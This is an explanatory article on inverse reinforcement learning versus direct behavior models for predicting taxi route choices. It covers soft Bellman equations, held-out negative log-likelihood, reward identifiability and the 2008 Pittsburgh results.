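# Reward-based models and direct behavior models compared on held-out human trajectories

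## Two ways to predict what people do next, and how they are scored

Much of what people do can be recorded as a series of choices, such as the roads a taxi took across a city, the moves of a chess game, or the steering and braking of a car. Researchers use two kinds of model to predict these choices. A reward-based model infers what a person wants, expressed as a numerical reward, and predicts that the person will plan to get it, though perhaps imperfectly. Inferring a reward from behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces behavior. A direct behavior model, also called a black-box predictor, learns from the records which action tends to follow which circumstances, without inferring what the person wants.

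Some people want the reward itself. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, mentions labor economists who study how workers choose between job offers, and driving engineers who need a reward to use in another algorithm. They predict unseen behavior mainly to check the reward. A direct model has no reward to check, but if it predicts the same people much better, the reward-based model is missing something about their behavior that is worth identifying.

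### One driver, one destination

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) models how taxi drivers in Pittsburgh choose routes to a known destination, and most later work on routes sets up the problem the same way. The *state* is the road segment the car is on, and the map has over 300,000 of them. An *action* is a move onto a connecting segment. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions, here one trip. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A *reward* is a number attached to each step, and on roads it is usually negative to reflect time, stress or fuel. States, actions, rewards and the rule for what follows each action together make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. On a road map that rule is deterministic, because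 a left turn always leads to the street on the left.

Ziebart and colleagues model the destination as an absorbing state, where the trip ends and costs stop. Two trips to different addresses are therefore slightly different decision processes, but the researchers assume that the same reward weights hold for both. This assumption lets them use a reward learned from trips to the airport to predict a trip to the hospital.

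### Predicting from an inferred reward

Travel time alone would make a poor reward. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper on the taxi drivers, cites earlier research in which only 35% of 2,517 recorded routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. So the model scores each road by a weighted sum of its features (road type, speed, lanes, turns) and infers the weights from the trips.

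Three equations, the soft Bellman equations, turn a reward into a prediction:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

The top line values an action as the immediate reward r plus the expected value of the next state s′. The discount γ shrinks later rewards; route models usually set it to 1, so that a minute lost late in the trip counts as much as a minute lost early. The middle line combines the values of all available actions into one value for the state. It uses log-sum-exp, which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a "soft" maximum, where ordinary planning would take the true maximum. The soft maximum is never below the true one and, as Kang shows, never exceeds it by more than the logarithm of the number of actions. The bottom line gives the policy, in which an action whose Q is one unit higher than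 another's is e (about 2.7) times as likely.

A toy map shows the equations at work. From the start, a highway leads straight to the destination at a reward of −3. A side street costs −1 and ends at a junction with two roads to the destination, one at −2 and one at −3. Working backwards from the destination, where V is 0, the junction has a value of log(e⁻² + e⁻³) = −1.69. The side street is then worth −1 − 1.69 = −2.69 against −3 for the highway, and the driver takes it with probability 0.58. At the junction the cheaper road gets probability 0.73. Multiplying along each route gives:

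| Route | Total reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | −3 | 0.42 |
| Side street, cheaper road | −3 | 0.42 |
| Side street, dearer road | −4 | 0.16 |

On any map with deterministic turns, if γ = 1, routes with equal total reward are equally likely, and a route with one unit less reward is e times less likely. This is because the intermediate values cancel when the turn probabilities are multiplied, leaving a route probability of exp(total reward − V(start)). *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of route and activity models, gives two conditions for this result. The traveler must be certain to reach the destination, and no loop may be so rewarding that driving around it forever is worthwhile. A model of this form is called *maximum entropy IRL*. It assigns probabilities to whole routes, which not every reward-based model does.

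Fitting adjusts the weights to make the recorded routes as probable as possible. The fitted model's expected mileage on each kind of road then equals the drivers' own, apart from any difference caused by a penalty on large weights. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. The fitted model should do the same on average for the same starts and destinations.

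Researchers explain in two ways why a driver sometimes takes the worse route. Econometricians, who arrived at the same model under the name *dynamic discrete choice*, assume that each option carries a random extra payoff that the driver sees and the analyst does not. Machine-learning researchers assume that the driver gets a bonus for spreading choices across the options. Kang proves that, with the noise suitably scaled, both assumptions lead to exactly these equations, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. Even when the model fits well, we can't tell from the fit whether the driver was careless or had reasons that the map doesn't include.

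### Predicting the action directly

A direct behavior model fits π directly. The oldest kind is a Markov table, built by counting. *TrajGAIL* (2020), a paper on generating vehicle trajectories, uses one as a baseline, in which the probability of moving from road j to road i is the number of recorded moves from j to i divided by all recorded moves out of j. If 100 cars came to the end of a road and 70 went straight on, the table gives "straight on" a probability of 0.7. The table can also condition on the last several roads or on the destination, but the counts then shrink quickly, since perhaps only two of those 100 cars were going to a particular hospital.

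Behavior cloning replaces the counts with supervised learning. A function, usually a neural network, takes the state as input and returns action probabilities, and training raises the probability of each recorded action. Unlike a table, which treats each state separately, the function can share what it learns between similar states. Sequence models also condition on everything that came before. In a recurrent network, as Wu, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Modeling Trajectories with Recurrent Neural Networks*, each new road updates a hidden state, which therefore depends on all roads so far. Transformers attend to the whole past sequence. Work on route choice now uses both reward-based and direct behavior models. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) mentions neural rewards learned from trips as well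 as RoutesFormer, a sequence model that exploits longer-range patterns in them.

Both families can use neural networks. A model that computes its reward with a deep network is still reward-based if it predicts by planning for that reward. A reward that can take any value at every state and action can reproduce any policy, so having a reward does little by itself to restrict a model. The restrictions that distinguish a reward-based model come from the researcher's choice to use a modest set of features, the same weights for every destination, and a planner.

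Suppose a bridge closes. With a reward-based model, the researcher removes the bridge from the map and solves the equations again, and turn probabilities shift even miles away. A Markov table still holds the counts from when the bridge was open. Ziebart and colleagues explicitly make this argument for modeling the reasons behind actions. But reward-based models rely on assumptions that may be false, including that a driver's next turn depends only on the current road and the destination. Tran and colleagues list memory and habitual plans among the things that can break this assumption. For example, a sequence model can easily capture a driver's habit of always following one favorite street with another, but a planner has difficulty representing it.

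### Held-out negative log-likelihood

Both families of model assign a probability to each available action, so the researcher can score them the same way. Before fitting the models, the researcher sets aside some trajectories (the *held-out data*). After fitting, the researcher checks how much probability each model assigned to the actions people took in those trajectories.

Say a trip involved three choices, and a model gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 to the turns the driver took. The probability of the trip is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Its *negative log-likelihood* (NLL) is minus the natural logarithm of 0.36, or 1.02 *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. The average is 0.34 nats per decision, and lower is better. The three choices contribute 0.11, 0.22 and 0.69, so most of the score comes from the turn where the model was unsure. If the model gave a probability of zero to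 a turn the driver took, the whole score would be infinite, so builders of Markov tables add a little probability for turns that nobody in the training data took.

Accuracy is the share of choices where the model's top-ranked action was the one the person took. It misses most of the differences in probability that negative log-likelihood (NLL) captures. For example, a second model might give a probability of 0.51 to each of the three turns. If each turn was the top-ranked option under both models, both have an accuracy of 100%, but the second model gives the whole trip a probability of only 0.13, for an NLL of 2.02.

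The difference between two NLLs on the same trajectories is the *likelihood gap*, and its exponential is a ratio of probabilities. Here the gap is 1.00 nat, so the better model gave the trip about 2.7 times the probability. Small gaps per decision add up over a trip. A gap of 0.1 nats is a factor of only 1.1 at each turn, but over fifty turns it adds up to 5 nats, a factor of nearly 150. The exponential of the average gap over many trips is the geometric mean of the ratios for each trip, so the model that is worse on average may still have given a higher probability to any single trip.

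### What makes two scores comparable

Two scores can be compared only if they are computed on the same trips and in the same units. The two taxi papers of 2008 meet neither condition, even though the same people wrote them and both use GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers. One trains on 20% of the trips, tests on the rest and reports an average log probability per path. The other trains on 80% and reports an average per decision, so the two results cannot be converted to a common scale.

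A per-decision score also depends on what counts as a decision. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues scored only intersections with more than one option, where guessing uniformly at random gives a loss of 0.781 nats per decision. They point out that earlier evaluations had included places with only one way to go, which made up 95% of the decisions in one case. These forced moves add no loss, so including them in that proportion would lower the random guesser's loss to about 0.04 nats per decision, which looks excellent even though the guesses are no better.

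NLL scores on recorded driving can mislead because they depend on the units. Many driving models predict a position in meters using a probability density, which can exceed one. Switching from meters to centimeters raises the NLL by 4.6 nats per coordinate without any change to the model. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) also warn, in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, that a density fitted to data stored as whole numbers can reach arbitrarily high likelihoods, even on test data.

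Restricting a model to the available actions can improve its NLL substantially while barely changing its accuracy. Wu and colleagues compared a plain recurrent network, which spreads its probability over every road in the city, with a version that sets the probability of all unconnected roads to zero. On their larger Porto taxi dataset, with no destination given, the plain network was 92.2% accurate and the restricted one 92.4%, but their NLLs were 9.97 and 8.13. (These must be totals per trip. Every junction on their maps has fewer than six exits, so even a uniform guess among the exits would score under 1.8 nats per decision.) The gap of 1.84 nats means that the restricted network makes the recorded trips about six times as probable, and this gain comes from building in the map rather than from a better model of drivers. A planner that works on the road network gets the same benefit automatically,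 so for a fair comparison, the model it is compared with needs the map too.

Differences in the models' inputs also affect the comparison. Adding the destination to the restricted network's inputs cut its NLL on the same dataset from 8.13 to 3.96, a factor of about 65 in probability and more than twice the effect of the map. Past trips and the driver's identity raise the same problem. If a sequence model can draw on a driver's history while the reward-based model pools all drivers together, part of the gap measures the value of the history. Tran and colleagues object to calling a neural model intrinsically superior when the simpler choice model lacked its inputs, and they would also equalize the effort spent on tuning. They also object to random splits by trip, which put the same traveler, the same destination and neighboring roads into both training and test data. A direct model may then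 do well by remembering particular roads, so its performance with new drivers or in another part of town needs to be tested separately.

### After the true history, or on its own

All the scores so far measure how well a model predicts the next action given the true history. If the model would have left the driver's route at the second junction, the score records the low probability it gave the driver's actual turn, but the model still predicts the third turn from the driver's actual position. *Flow-ERD* (Hwang, Om and colleagues, 2026), a paper on simulating traffic, explains how generation differs. During behavior cloning the model always conditions on logged history, but in a simulation it conditions on its own previous outputs. One odd move takes it to a situation that is rare in the data, where its next prediction is likely to be worse, and the errors compound.

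NLL still scores whole trajectories, because on a deterministic road map the product of the next-turn probabilities is exactly the chance that the model, choosing every turn itself, would reproduce the recorded trip. It doesn't measure where the model goes the rest of the time. Theis and colleagues give an extreme example with images. If a good model is mixed with pure noise so that 99 samples in 100 are garbage, the log-likelihood drops by at most log 100, or 4.61 nats. On a trip with three choices, that could be about 1.5 nats per decision, which is ruinous. Over 500 choices, it is under 0.01 nats per decision, which few readers of a results table would notice. Conversely, a lookup table that replays recorded trips generates flawless driving but scores badly on a new route, because it gives that route almost no probability.

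It is less clear how far the two kinds of score diverge in practice. Driving researchers call scoring on logged situations *open-loop* and letting the model drive *closed-loop*. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.90 between a four-second open-loop benchmark and a closed-loop one, and suggests that small deviations compound over longer routes. *LaWanle* (2026), a paper on why driving models fail at simple turns, cites evidence that the two rank planners differently on another benchmark. Neither finding is directly about likelihood, since these benchmarks measure driving quality or distance from the logged path. The correlation study also cites a more relevant result from the company Waymo. Within one family of model architectures, open-loop loss predicted closed-loop failures along a regular curve, but the relationship broke down across architectures.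 A planner with an inferred reward and a network trained on raw actions have very different architectures, so a lead in held-out NLL is weak evidence about which would generate more lifelike trips.

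## What a likelihood gap can and cannot mean in theory

Suppose a direct behavior model assigns higher likelihood to held-out trips than a reward-based model does, and both used the same map, destination and description of the driver's situation. The gap is evidence against the assumptions that the researcher built into the reward-based model, though the score alone doesn't show which of them failed. It also doesn't show that the drivers were not pursuing a reward, because for any behavior that depends only on the state, some reward reproduces it exactly.

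### A reward that reproduces any policy

Take any policy π that gives every available action some probability, such as the output of a well-trained neural network. Let the reward for each action be the logarithm of its probability under π:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s)

With this reward, V = 0 in every state satisfies the soft Bellman equations. If V is 0 everywhere, Q(s,a) equals the reward, log π(a|s). Then V(s) = log Σₐ exp(log π(a|s)) = log Σₐ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0, as assumed. The planner's policy is exp(Q − V), which equals π.

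The equations have no other solution. Kang shows that when γ is below 1, applying the equations once to two candidate Qs multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ, so two different candidates can't both be solutions. On a road map with γ = 1, V(start) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(total reward) over all routes. With the log-policy reward, each term is the probability of one route under π. If π is sure to reach the destination, these probabilities add up to 1 and V is again 0.

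The log-policy reward belongs to a large family. Writing out Q in the equation for the policy and solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that V can be any function of the state when γ is below 1. Each V gives exactly one reward that produces π, and these are the only rewards that do. The reward is not unique because it has more unknowns than the policy can determine. With ten states and three actions in each, a reward consists of 30 numbers. The policy supplies only 20, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to one. Ten numbers therefore remain free, one for each state, however much behavior the researcher records.

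On the toy map from the previous section, the soft values are −2.14 at the start and −1.69 at the junction. Here are the original rewards next to the logarithms of the resulting turn probabilities:

| Road | Original reward | Log-policy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | −3 | −0.86 |
| Side street | −1 | −0.55 |
| Cheaper road from the junction | −2 | −0.31 |
| Dearer road from the junction | −3 | −1.31 |

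The total reward of each of the three routes rises by 2.14, so their probabilities stay the same. But the side street's reward was 2 higher than the highway's and is now only 0.31 higher, because the log-policy reward already accounts for the roads that follow.

A flexible method can learn the log-policy reward unintentionally. Adversarial IRL trains a classifier to tell recorded moves from moves generated by the model's own policy, and uses the classifier's score f as the reward. The classifier's estimated probability that a move was recorded is exp f/(exp f + π), where π is the probability the policy assigns to that move. If training succeeds completely, the two kinds of move are indistinguishable and this estimate is one half everywhere, so f = log π. Kang points out that a researcher could have got the same information by estimating the action probabilities directly. Turning it into a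 reward that could apply elsewhere also requires that the reward depend only on the state, that transitions be deterministic, that the map be suitably connected, and that training reach the exact optimum.

With unlimited data, a model with an unrestricted reward can achieve at least as high a likelihood as a direct model that uses the same state. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) state in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the log-policy reward achieves the lowest expected NLL of any bounded reward. When a reward-based model does worse than a direct model, the cause must be a restriction on the model, too little data, or a failure to find the best fit.

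### Where a reward-based model can lose

Each of the restrictions that researchers usually impose can cost some likelihood, and so can a poor fit.

| Source of the loss | Example |
|---|---|
| Reward features | The reward includes minutes and turns, but drivers also avoid a frightening junction |
| One reward for all destinations | Drivers pay tolls on the way to the airport but not on the way to the gym |
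| Missing memory | The next turn depends on a turn made ten minutes ago |
| The assumed planner | Drivers look only two junctions ahead, or don't know about a shortcut |
| Pooled individuals | Half of the drivers love highways and half avoid them, but the model has one set of weights |
| Imperfect optimization | The researcher's fitting algorithm stops short of the best weights |

If a model that shares one reward across destinations is correct, trips to one destination can be enough to determine how drivers get to another. On a road map with γ = 1, the log-policy reward for airport trips differs from the drivers' actual reward by V(s′) − V(s) at each step. Along a route these differences cancel except at the two ends, so the total reward of every route between the same two points changes by the same amount. A planner could therefore use the airport reward for trips to the hospital and get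 the right turn probabilities, at least on routes that avoid the airport. A neural network that takes the destination as an input does not have to link the two kinds of trip in this way.

A reward-based model lacks memory when its state leaves out earlier turns. If the state includes the last ten turns, the log-policy argument applies again, and any sequence model that looks back ten turns can be matched by some reward on the larger state. This is difficult in practice because, with three exits at each junction, remembering ten turns can multiply the number of states by 59,049, and the planner has to solve for all of them.

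Imperfect optimization has nothing to do with the drivers, and more data doesn't always fix it. Kang examines methods that fit Q by minimizing the squared difference between the two sides of its soft Bellman equation, using the single recorded next state. When the next state is random, the expected value of this square is the intended squared error plus γ² times the variance of V(s′). Because the variance also depends on Q, minimizing the sum biases the estimate of Q even with unlimited data. The variance is zero on a deterministic road map but usually positive in a game against another player.

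Tran and colleagues describe a traveler who avoids a tolled road. The reason might be the price, but it might also be a school deadline, lack of access to a vehicle, incomplete information, a gap in the GPS record, or congestion caused by other travelers. Several of these causes have little to do with what the traveler wants. An unrestricted reward can absorb the effects of all six, which improves the fit, but the researcher may then mistake the effect of a deadline for a dislike of tolls.

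### Entropy, error and sample size

If behavior is partly random, no model can bring the expected NLL down to zero. For a state in which people follow π and a model predicts q,

expected NLL = H(π) + KL(π‖q)

The entropy H(π) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the expected loss from predicting the true probabilities π. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σₐ π(a|s) log[π(a|s)/q(a|s)], is the extra loss from predicting q instead, and it is zero only if q equals π. If 70% of drivers go straight on and 30% turn off, the entropy is 0.61 nats. A model that predicts 50/50 has an expected loss of 0.69 nats, so its divergence is 0.08 nats.

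Both models' scores on the same decisions include the entropy of those decisions, so it cancels in the likelihood gap, leaving only the difference between the models' divergences from human behavior. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that either model fits well. If a reward-based model ties with a neural network, both may have captured everything predictable or both may have missed the same things, and we can't tell which without knowing the entropy of real driving.

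The divergence of a fitted model has parts of its own. Commenges (2008), in *Statistical models, likelihood, penalized likelihood and hierarchical likelihood*, defines a model's *misspecification risk* as the smallest divergence that any setting of its parameters can reach. This is zero if the model's assumptions hold. Fitting to limited data adds a sampling cost, because the estimated parameters miss the best ones. If the rival model also sees parts of the past that the reward-based model's state leaves out, the reward-based model's score has four parts:

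expected NLL = entropy given the full history + information missing from the state + misspecification risk + sampling cost

The information missing from the state is how much the entropy of a person's next action would fall if the history were also known. No reward defined on the state without that history can recover this information.

When a correctly specified model with k parameters is fitted by maximum likelihood to n independent observations, sampling error in the estimates raises its expected loss on new data by about k/(2n) nats per observation. Ostrovskii and Bach (2018) review the classical derivation in *Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators using Self-concordance*. As n grows, the distribution of 2n times the excess loss approaches a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom, which has mean k.

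Estimation error can decide which model predicts held-out decisions better. With 100,000 decisions, it adds 0.000025 nats per decision to the loss of a reward-based model with five fitted weights, and 0.05 to that of a Markov table with 10,000 free probabilities. If the reward-based model also has a misspecification risk of 0.02 nats and the table has none, the reward-based model does better by 0.03 nats even though its assumptions are false. With a million decisions, the table's estimation error falls to 0.005 nats and the table does better by 0.015. A reward-based model's lead on a small dataset therefore does not prove that its account of behavior is right.

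These figures are rough because the approximation depends on conditions that trajectory models often don't meet. When the model is misspecified, an *effective dimension* replaces k, and it can be larger or smaller than k. For example, if a model with one unknown mean assumes that the data have a variance of 1 and the real variance is 4, the effective dimension is 4, although k is 1. The approximation also needs a large n. For a class of models that includes logistic regression, Ostrovskii and Bach's general bound requires a number of observations that grows with the product of k and the effective dimension. Ten times as many parameters may then require a hundred times as much data, although under a further assumption about the data the growth is close to proportional.

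Trips by the same driver aren't independent either. If 100 drivers each repeat one route for 50 days, their 5,000 trips give about as much information about the routes' shares as 100 independent trips would. Error in the estimated shares then lowers the log-likelihood of new drivers' trips by about 0.005 nats per trip, rather than the 0.0001 that the formula gives for n = 5,000.

Counting parameters can also mislead. The formula assumes that changing any combination of parameters affects the loss, but in an unrestricted reward, V(s) can change without affecting the policy. The right k is then the number of free probabilities in the policy. For models fitted with a penalty, *Finite sample expansions and risk bounds in high-dimensional SLS models* (2024) replaces the parameter count with an effective dimension, which can stay small even if the number of parameters is infinite. A neural network's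 weight count is therefore not a sound basis for estimating how much loss comes from fitting it to a finite sample.

### A habit that looks like a preference

Two routes lead from a suburb to the city center, one taking 10 minutes and the other 12. Each driver takes the same route every morning, with 70% on the faster route and 30% on the slower one. A researcher pools all the drivers and fits a logit, which is the soft Bellman policy for a single decision, with travel time as the only feature. The log odds of 70 to 30 are 0.85 and the routes differ by two minutes, so the fitted penalty is 0.42 per minute. The logit's log loss is 0.61 nats per trip. A direct model that is given each driver's past trips and assigns 99% probability to the usual route has a log loss of 0.01.

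The logit scores 0.60 nats per trip worse because its state doesn't include who is driving or what that person did yesterday. None of this gap is misspecification risk, because 70% and 30% are the correct probabilities for someone who knows only the travel times.

Now roadworks slow the first route from 10 minutes to 14, two minutes longer than the other route. The logit predicts that the first route's share will drop from 70% to 30%, while pure habit keeps it at 70%. We can't tell from the old records which forecast is right, because at least two kinds of driver could have produced them. Some people stop thinking about their route once they have learned it. Others have a lasting taste for one route, perhaps because they like the view, and weigh it against the travel times every morning. As long as neither the taste nor the times change, they make the same choice each day, just as habitual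 drivers do. If these tastes vary between drivers in the way the logit assumes for its random payoffs, 70% of drivers prefer the first route when it takes 10 minutes and 30% still prefer it at 14.

The two models would earn these scores, in nats per trip:

| | Pooled logit | Habit model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the roadworks | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| First trip afterwards, if drivers act from habit | 0.95 | 0.01 |
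| First trip afterwards, if drivers have lasting tastes | 0.61 | 1.85 |

In the last row, 40% of all drivers switch, and the habit model gave each of them only a 1% chance of doing so. The logit predicts the right shares but not which drivers will switch. A model with both a time penalty and lasting individual tastes would score 0.48, because it implies that nobody on the second route has a reason to move. Such a model is still reward-based, but it drops the assumption that all drivers are alike.

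The figure of 0.42 per minute is also weak because it rests on a single comparison. Any other difference between the two routes could explain the 70/30 split equally well. If drivers choose the first route for its scenery and don't care about two minutes, its share stays at 70% after the roadworks even if habit plays no part. Researchers can separate such explanations with experiments that change the surroundings, since observing more trips under the old conditions won't help.

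### Different rewards with the same fit

Two reward-based models can fit equally well and still have different rewards, as in the two columns for the toy map. Those rewards are related by *potential shaping*, which gives each state s a number Φ(s), called a potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this never changes which policies are optimal for an ordinary planner. They also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies is multiplying the reward by a positive number.

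The same ambiguity holds for the soft planners in this literature. The family of rewards above is the log-policy reward plus shaping with Φ = −V. If the reward may also depend on the next state, moving reward between an action's possible next states also leaves the policy unchanged, provided the action's expected reward stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that shaping and this redistribution, alone or combined, are the only changes to the reward that preserve the maximum causal entropy policy.

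Whether this matters for prediction depends on what changes. Suppose the cheaper road from the junction closes. With the original rewards, the side street is worth −4 and the highway −3, so 27% of drivers take the side street. With the log-policy rewards, the values are −1.86 and −0.86, which also give 27%. Van der Laan and colleagues prove more generally that if the transitions and the discount stay the same, every reward in the family predicts the same response to the removal of an action.

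This weakens one argument for inferring rewards. A researcher who has only a direct model's turn probabilities for a destination could use their logarithms as rewards, delete a closed bridge from the map and solve the equations again. If drivers are soft-optimal planners, the resulting forecast will be as good as one from their true reward.

The two sets of rewards give different predictions when an action leads somewhere new. Suppose the city extends the side street straight to the destination, at the same reward as before. Under the original rewards, the side street now has a total of −1 and the other route −3, so 88% of drivers should take the side street. Under the log-policy rewards, the totals are −0.55 and −0.86, which predict 58%, the same as before the extension. The prediction doesn't change because the log-policy reward for the side street still includes the penalty for a junction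 that drivers no longer have to cross.

Observing people in both environments can therefore narrow down the reward. Cao and colleagues assume that two groups share a reward but face different transitions or discount the future differently. The logarithm of the ratio of their two policies doesn't contain the reward, which leaves linear equations in the two unknown value functions. Each state has one equation per action but only two unknowns. If the environments differ enough, either the equations determine the reward up to a constant or no shared reward exists. If none exists, the groups want different things or at least one of them doesn't plan as the model assumes. If the environments are too alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the reward.

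Tran and colleagues warn that adding a constant to the reward is harmless only when episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled. Road trips end at a destination, so an extra −1 for every road segment favors routes with fewer segments. Recording trips to more destinations doesn't help identify the reward when γ = 1, because shaping adds the same amount to every route between two points, wherever those points are.

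If there is only one environment, the researcher needs a further assumption to identify the reward. Econometricians often assume they know the reward of one action in each state. Kang's example is a classic study of bus maintenance, where that action is replacing the engine. The recorded choices then determine all the other rewards. This assumption doesn't restrict which policies the model can produce, so no likelihood score can test whether the assumed value is right. Limiting the reward to a small set of features can also pick out one reward from the family. On the toy map, requiring the reward to be a fixed weight times known travel times would generally rule out the log-policy version. Unlike an assumed value, a limit on features can make the model score worse than a direct one.

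All of these results take the planner as given. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption and treat a person as a reward and a planner that turns rewards into behavior. Any reward then fits any behavior, given a suitable planner. For example, the planner can ignore the reward and always output the recorded policy. A greedy planner, which looks only at the next action, also fits the behavior if the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. That reward is a deterministic relative of the log-policy reward.

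Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest pair doesn't solve the problem, because these degenerate pairs are among the simplest. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. They also argue that any plausible pair has an opposite of about the same complexity, in which both the reward and the planner are reversed. The opposite of a driver who wants to arrive early and plans well is a driver who wants to arrive late and plans as badly as possible. Their argument depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, and they call some of the results semi-formal. Regardless of these caveats, the reversed pair predicts the same behavior as the original in every environment, so no held-out data or change of surroundings can rule it out. This doesn't matter for prediction, but a navigation system designed to satisfy the reversed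 reward would try to make drivers late.

Few researchers would propose the reversed driver, but a milder form of the problem affects every soft-optimal model. Van der Laan and colleagues note that the scale of the reward and the randomness in people's choices can't be identified separately. A penalty of 0.42 per minute fits a driver who cares little about time but chooses consistently, and it fits equally well a driver who cares a lot about time but chooses more randomly.

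## Taxi routes: simple rewards against Markov tables and recurrent networks

Two sets of experiments comparing reward-based and direct models on taxi trips had opposite results. In Pittsburgh in 2008, a reward-based model predicted held-out turns better than Markov tables did. In Porto and Shanghai in 2017, recurrent networks gave held-out trips a far higher probability than did a reward-based model of the type used in Pittsburgh. The experiments used different direct models, rewards and amounts of data, so the reversal has several possible causes.

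### Turns in Pittsburgh

For *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues tracked their 25 drivers for three months, logging each taxi's position every 6 to 10 seconds while it was moving. They matched over 100,000 miles of driving to the road map and split the data into trips wherever a taxi had barely moved for a while. Some of these splits are probably wrong, since a taxi letting out a passenger looks much like one waiting at a long red light.

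All drivers share one set of reward weights. Besides features for kinds of road and turn, each road segment has its own feature, so the model can learn that drivers avoid a particular street for reasons the map doesn't record. Other features combine the kind of road with the time of day and the day of the week, or come from live reports of accidents, congestion and closures. A penalty on large weights keeps the model from memorizing the training trips.

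The researchers fitted the weights to 80% of the trips and scored 55,725 turns from the rest:

| Model | Accuracy | NLL per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 46.4% | 0.781 |
| Best Markov tables using recent roads | 86.2% | 0.319 |
| Best Markov tables using the destination | 85.8% | 0.319 |
| Reward-based model without time and traffic | 91.0% | 0.240 |
| Reward-based model with time and traffic | 93.2% | 0.201 |

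(The accuracy and the NLL in each Markov row come from different versions of the table, so no single table was best at both.)

The full reward-based model beats the best table by 0.118 nats per decision, which makes each decision about 1.13 times as probable on average. The paper uses 1,881 withheld routes for another test. If the 55,725 turns come from those same routes, a trip has about 30 decisions, and the average trip is about 33 times as probable under the reward-based model as under the table. A third of the gap comes from the time and traffic features, which the tables lacked. Without those features, the factor for a trip is about 10.

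### Why more information made the tables worse

Matching the destination as well as the current road made a Markov table less accurate, even though where drivers are going affects where they turn. Ziebart and colleagues divided the map into a grid and counted turns separately for each destination cell. The table was 85.8% accurate with a single cell covering the whole map, 83.5% with a 10 × 10 grid, and 59.3% with a 2000 × 2000 grid, where its NLL was 0.551.

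The finest grid failed because it left very few turns to count for each table entry. If the table guessed at random where it had no match and was about 86% accurate elsewhere, it had a match for only about a third of the turns. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), a much larger study of routes, explains that a table of rewards needs one entry for each action in each state, while a table of turn probabilities needs that many entries for every destination. With Pittsburgh's 900,000 transitions and 300,000 possible destinations, a table of turn probabilities would need 270 billion entries. The training trips, four times as numerous as the test trips, would have contained roughly 220,000 turns with a real choice.

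Longer histories had the same problem. A table that matched the last 100 roads was 79.3% accurate. Letting it fall back on shorter histories when it found no match raised its accuracy to 85.1%, still below the 85.8% of a table that matched only the current road.

The reward-based model was also large, with a weight for each segment and more weights than there were training turns. It did well on sparse data because it still makes sensible predictions where there is no training data, whereas a table's prediction is only a guess at an intersection that appears in no training trip. For a street that no taxi used in training, the penalty limits how far the street's own weight can move, so the predicted reward depends mostly on the street's type, speed and number of lanes. The planner also still routes toward the destination.

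The difference is even clearer for whole routes. The test measured how often each model's most likely route matched at least 90% of the distance the driver covered. The tables reached this threshold on about 30% of routes. Predicting the fastest route, with nothing fitted to the drivers' choices, reached it on 44.0%, and the reward-based model on 61.0%. The 2008 result is therefore good evidence that planning predicts routes better than counting when data are scarce. It is only weak evidence about direct behavior models in general, because a table cannot apply what happened at one intersection to another.

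### Normalizing over turns or over routes

A planner can use more than one method to turn the same reward into probabilities. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart and colleagues compared two such methods on the Pittsburgh trips. The result shows how much a reward-based model's likelihood can depend on the assumed planner. It isn't evidence about whether direct models predict better, because both models are reward-based.

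The maximum entropy model uses the soft Bellman equations. The other model, an action-based one that earlier researchers had used for Bayesian IRL, gives each turn a probability proportional to exp Q\*, where Q\* is the total reward of the single best route that begins with that turn. The paper illustrates the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. Routes 1 and 2 leave A on the same road and separate later, while Route 3 leaves by its own road.

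In the action-based model, the two roads out of A are equally likely because the best route along each has the same reward. Route 3 therefore gets 50%, and routes 1 and 2 get 25% each. In the maximum entropy model, a road's probability also depends on how many good routes follow it. Two equally good continuations raise the soft value of the shared road by log 2, or 0.69, which makes that road twice as likely as the other and gives each of the three routes a probability of one third.

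Machine-learning researchers call the uneven result *label bias*. The model divides probability between routes only at the junction where they separate, so a route that passes many branches ends up with less probability than an equally good route that passes few. The best route may not be the most probable. The model can also give different probabilities to the same three roads on the way back from B to A, since they branch differently in that direction.

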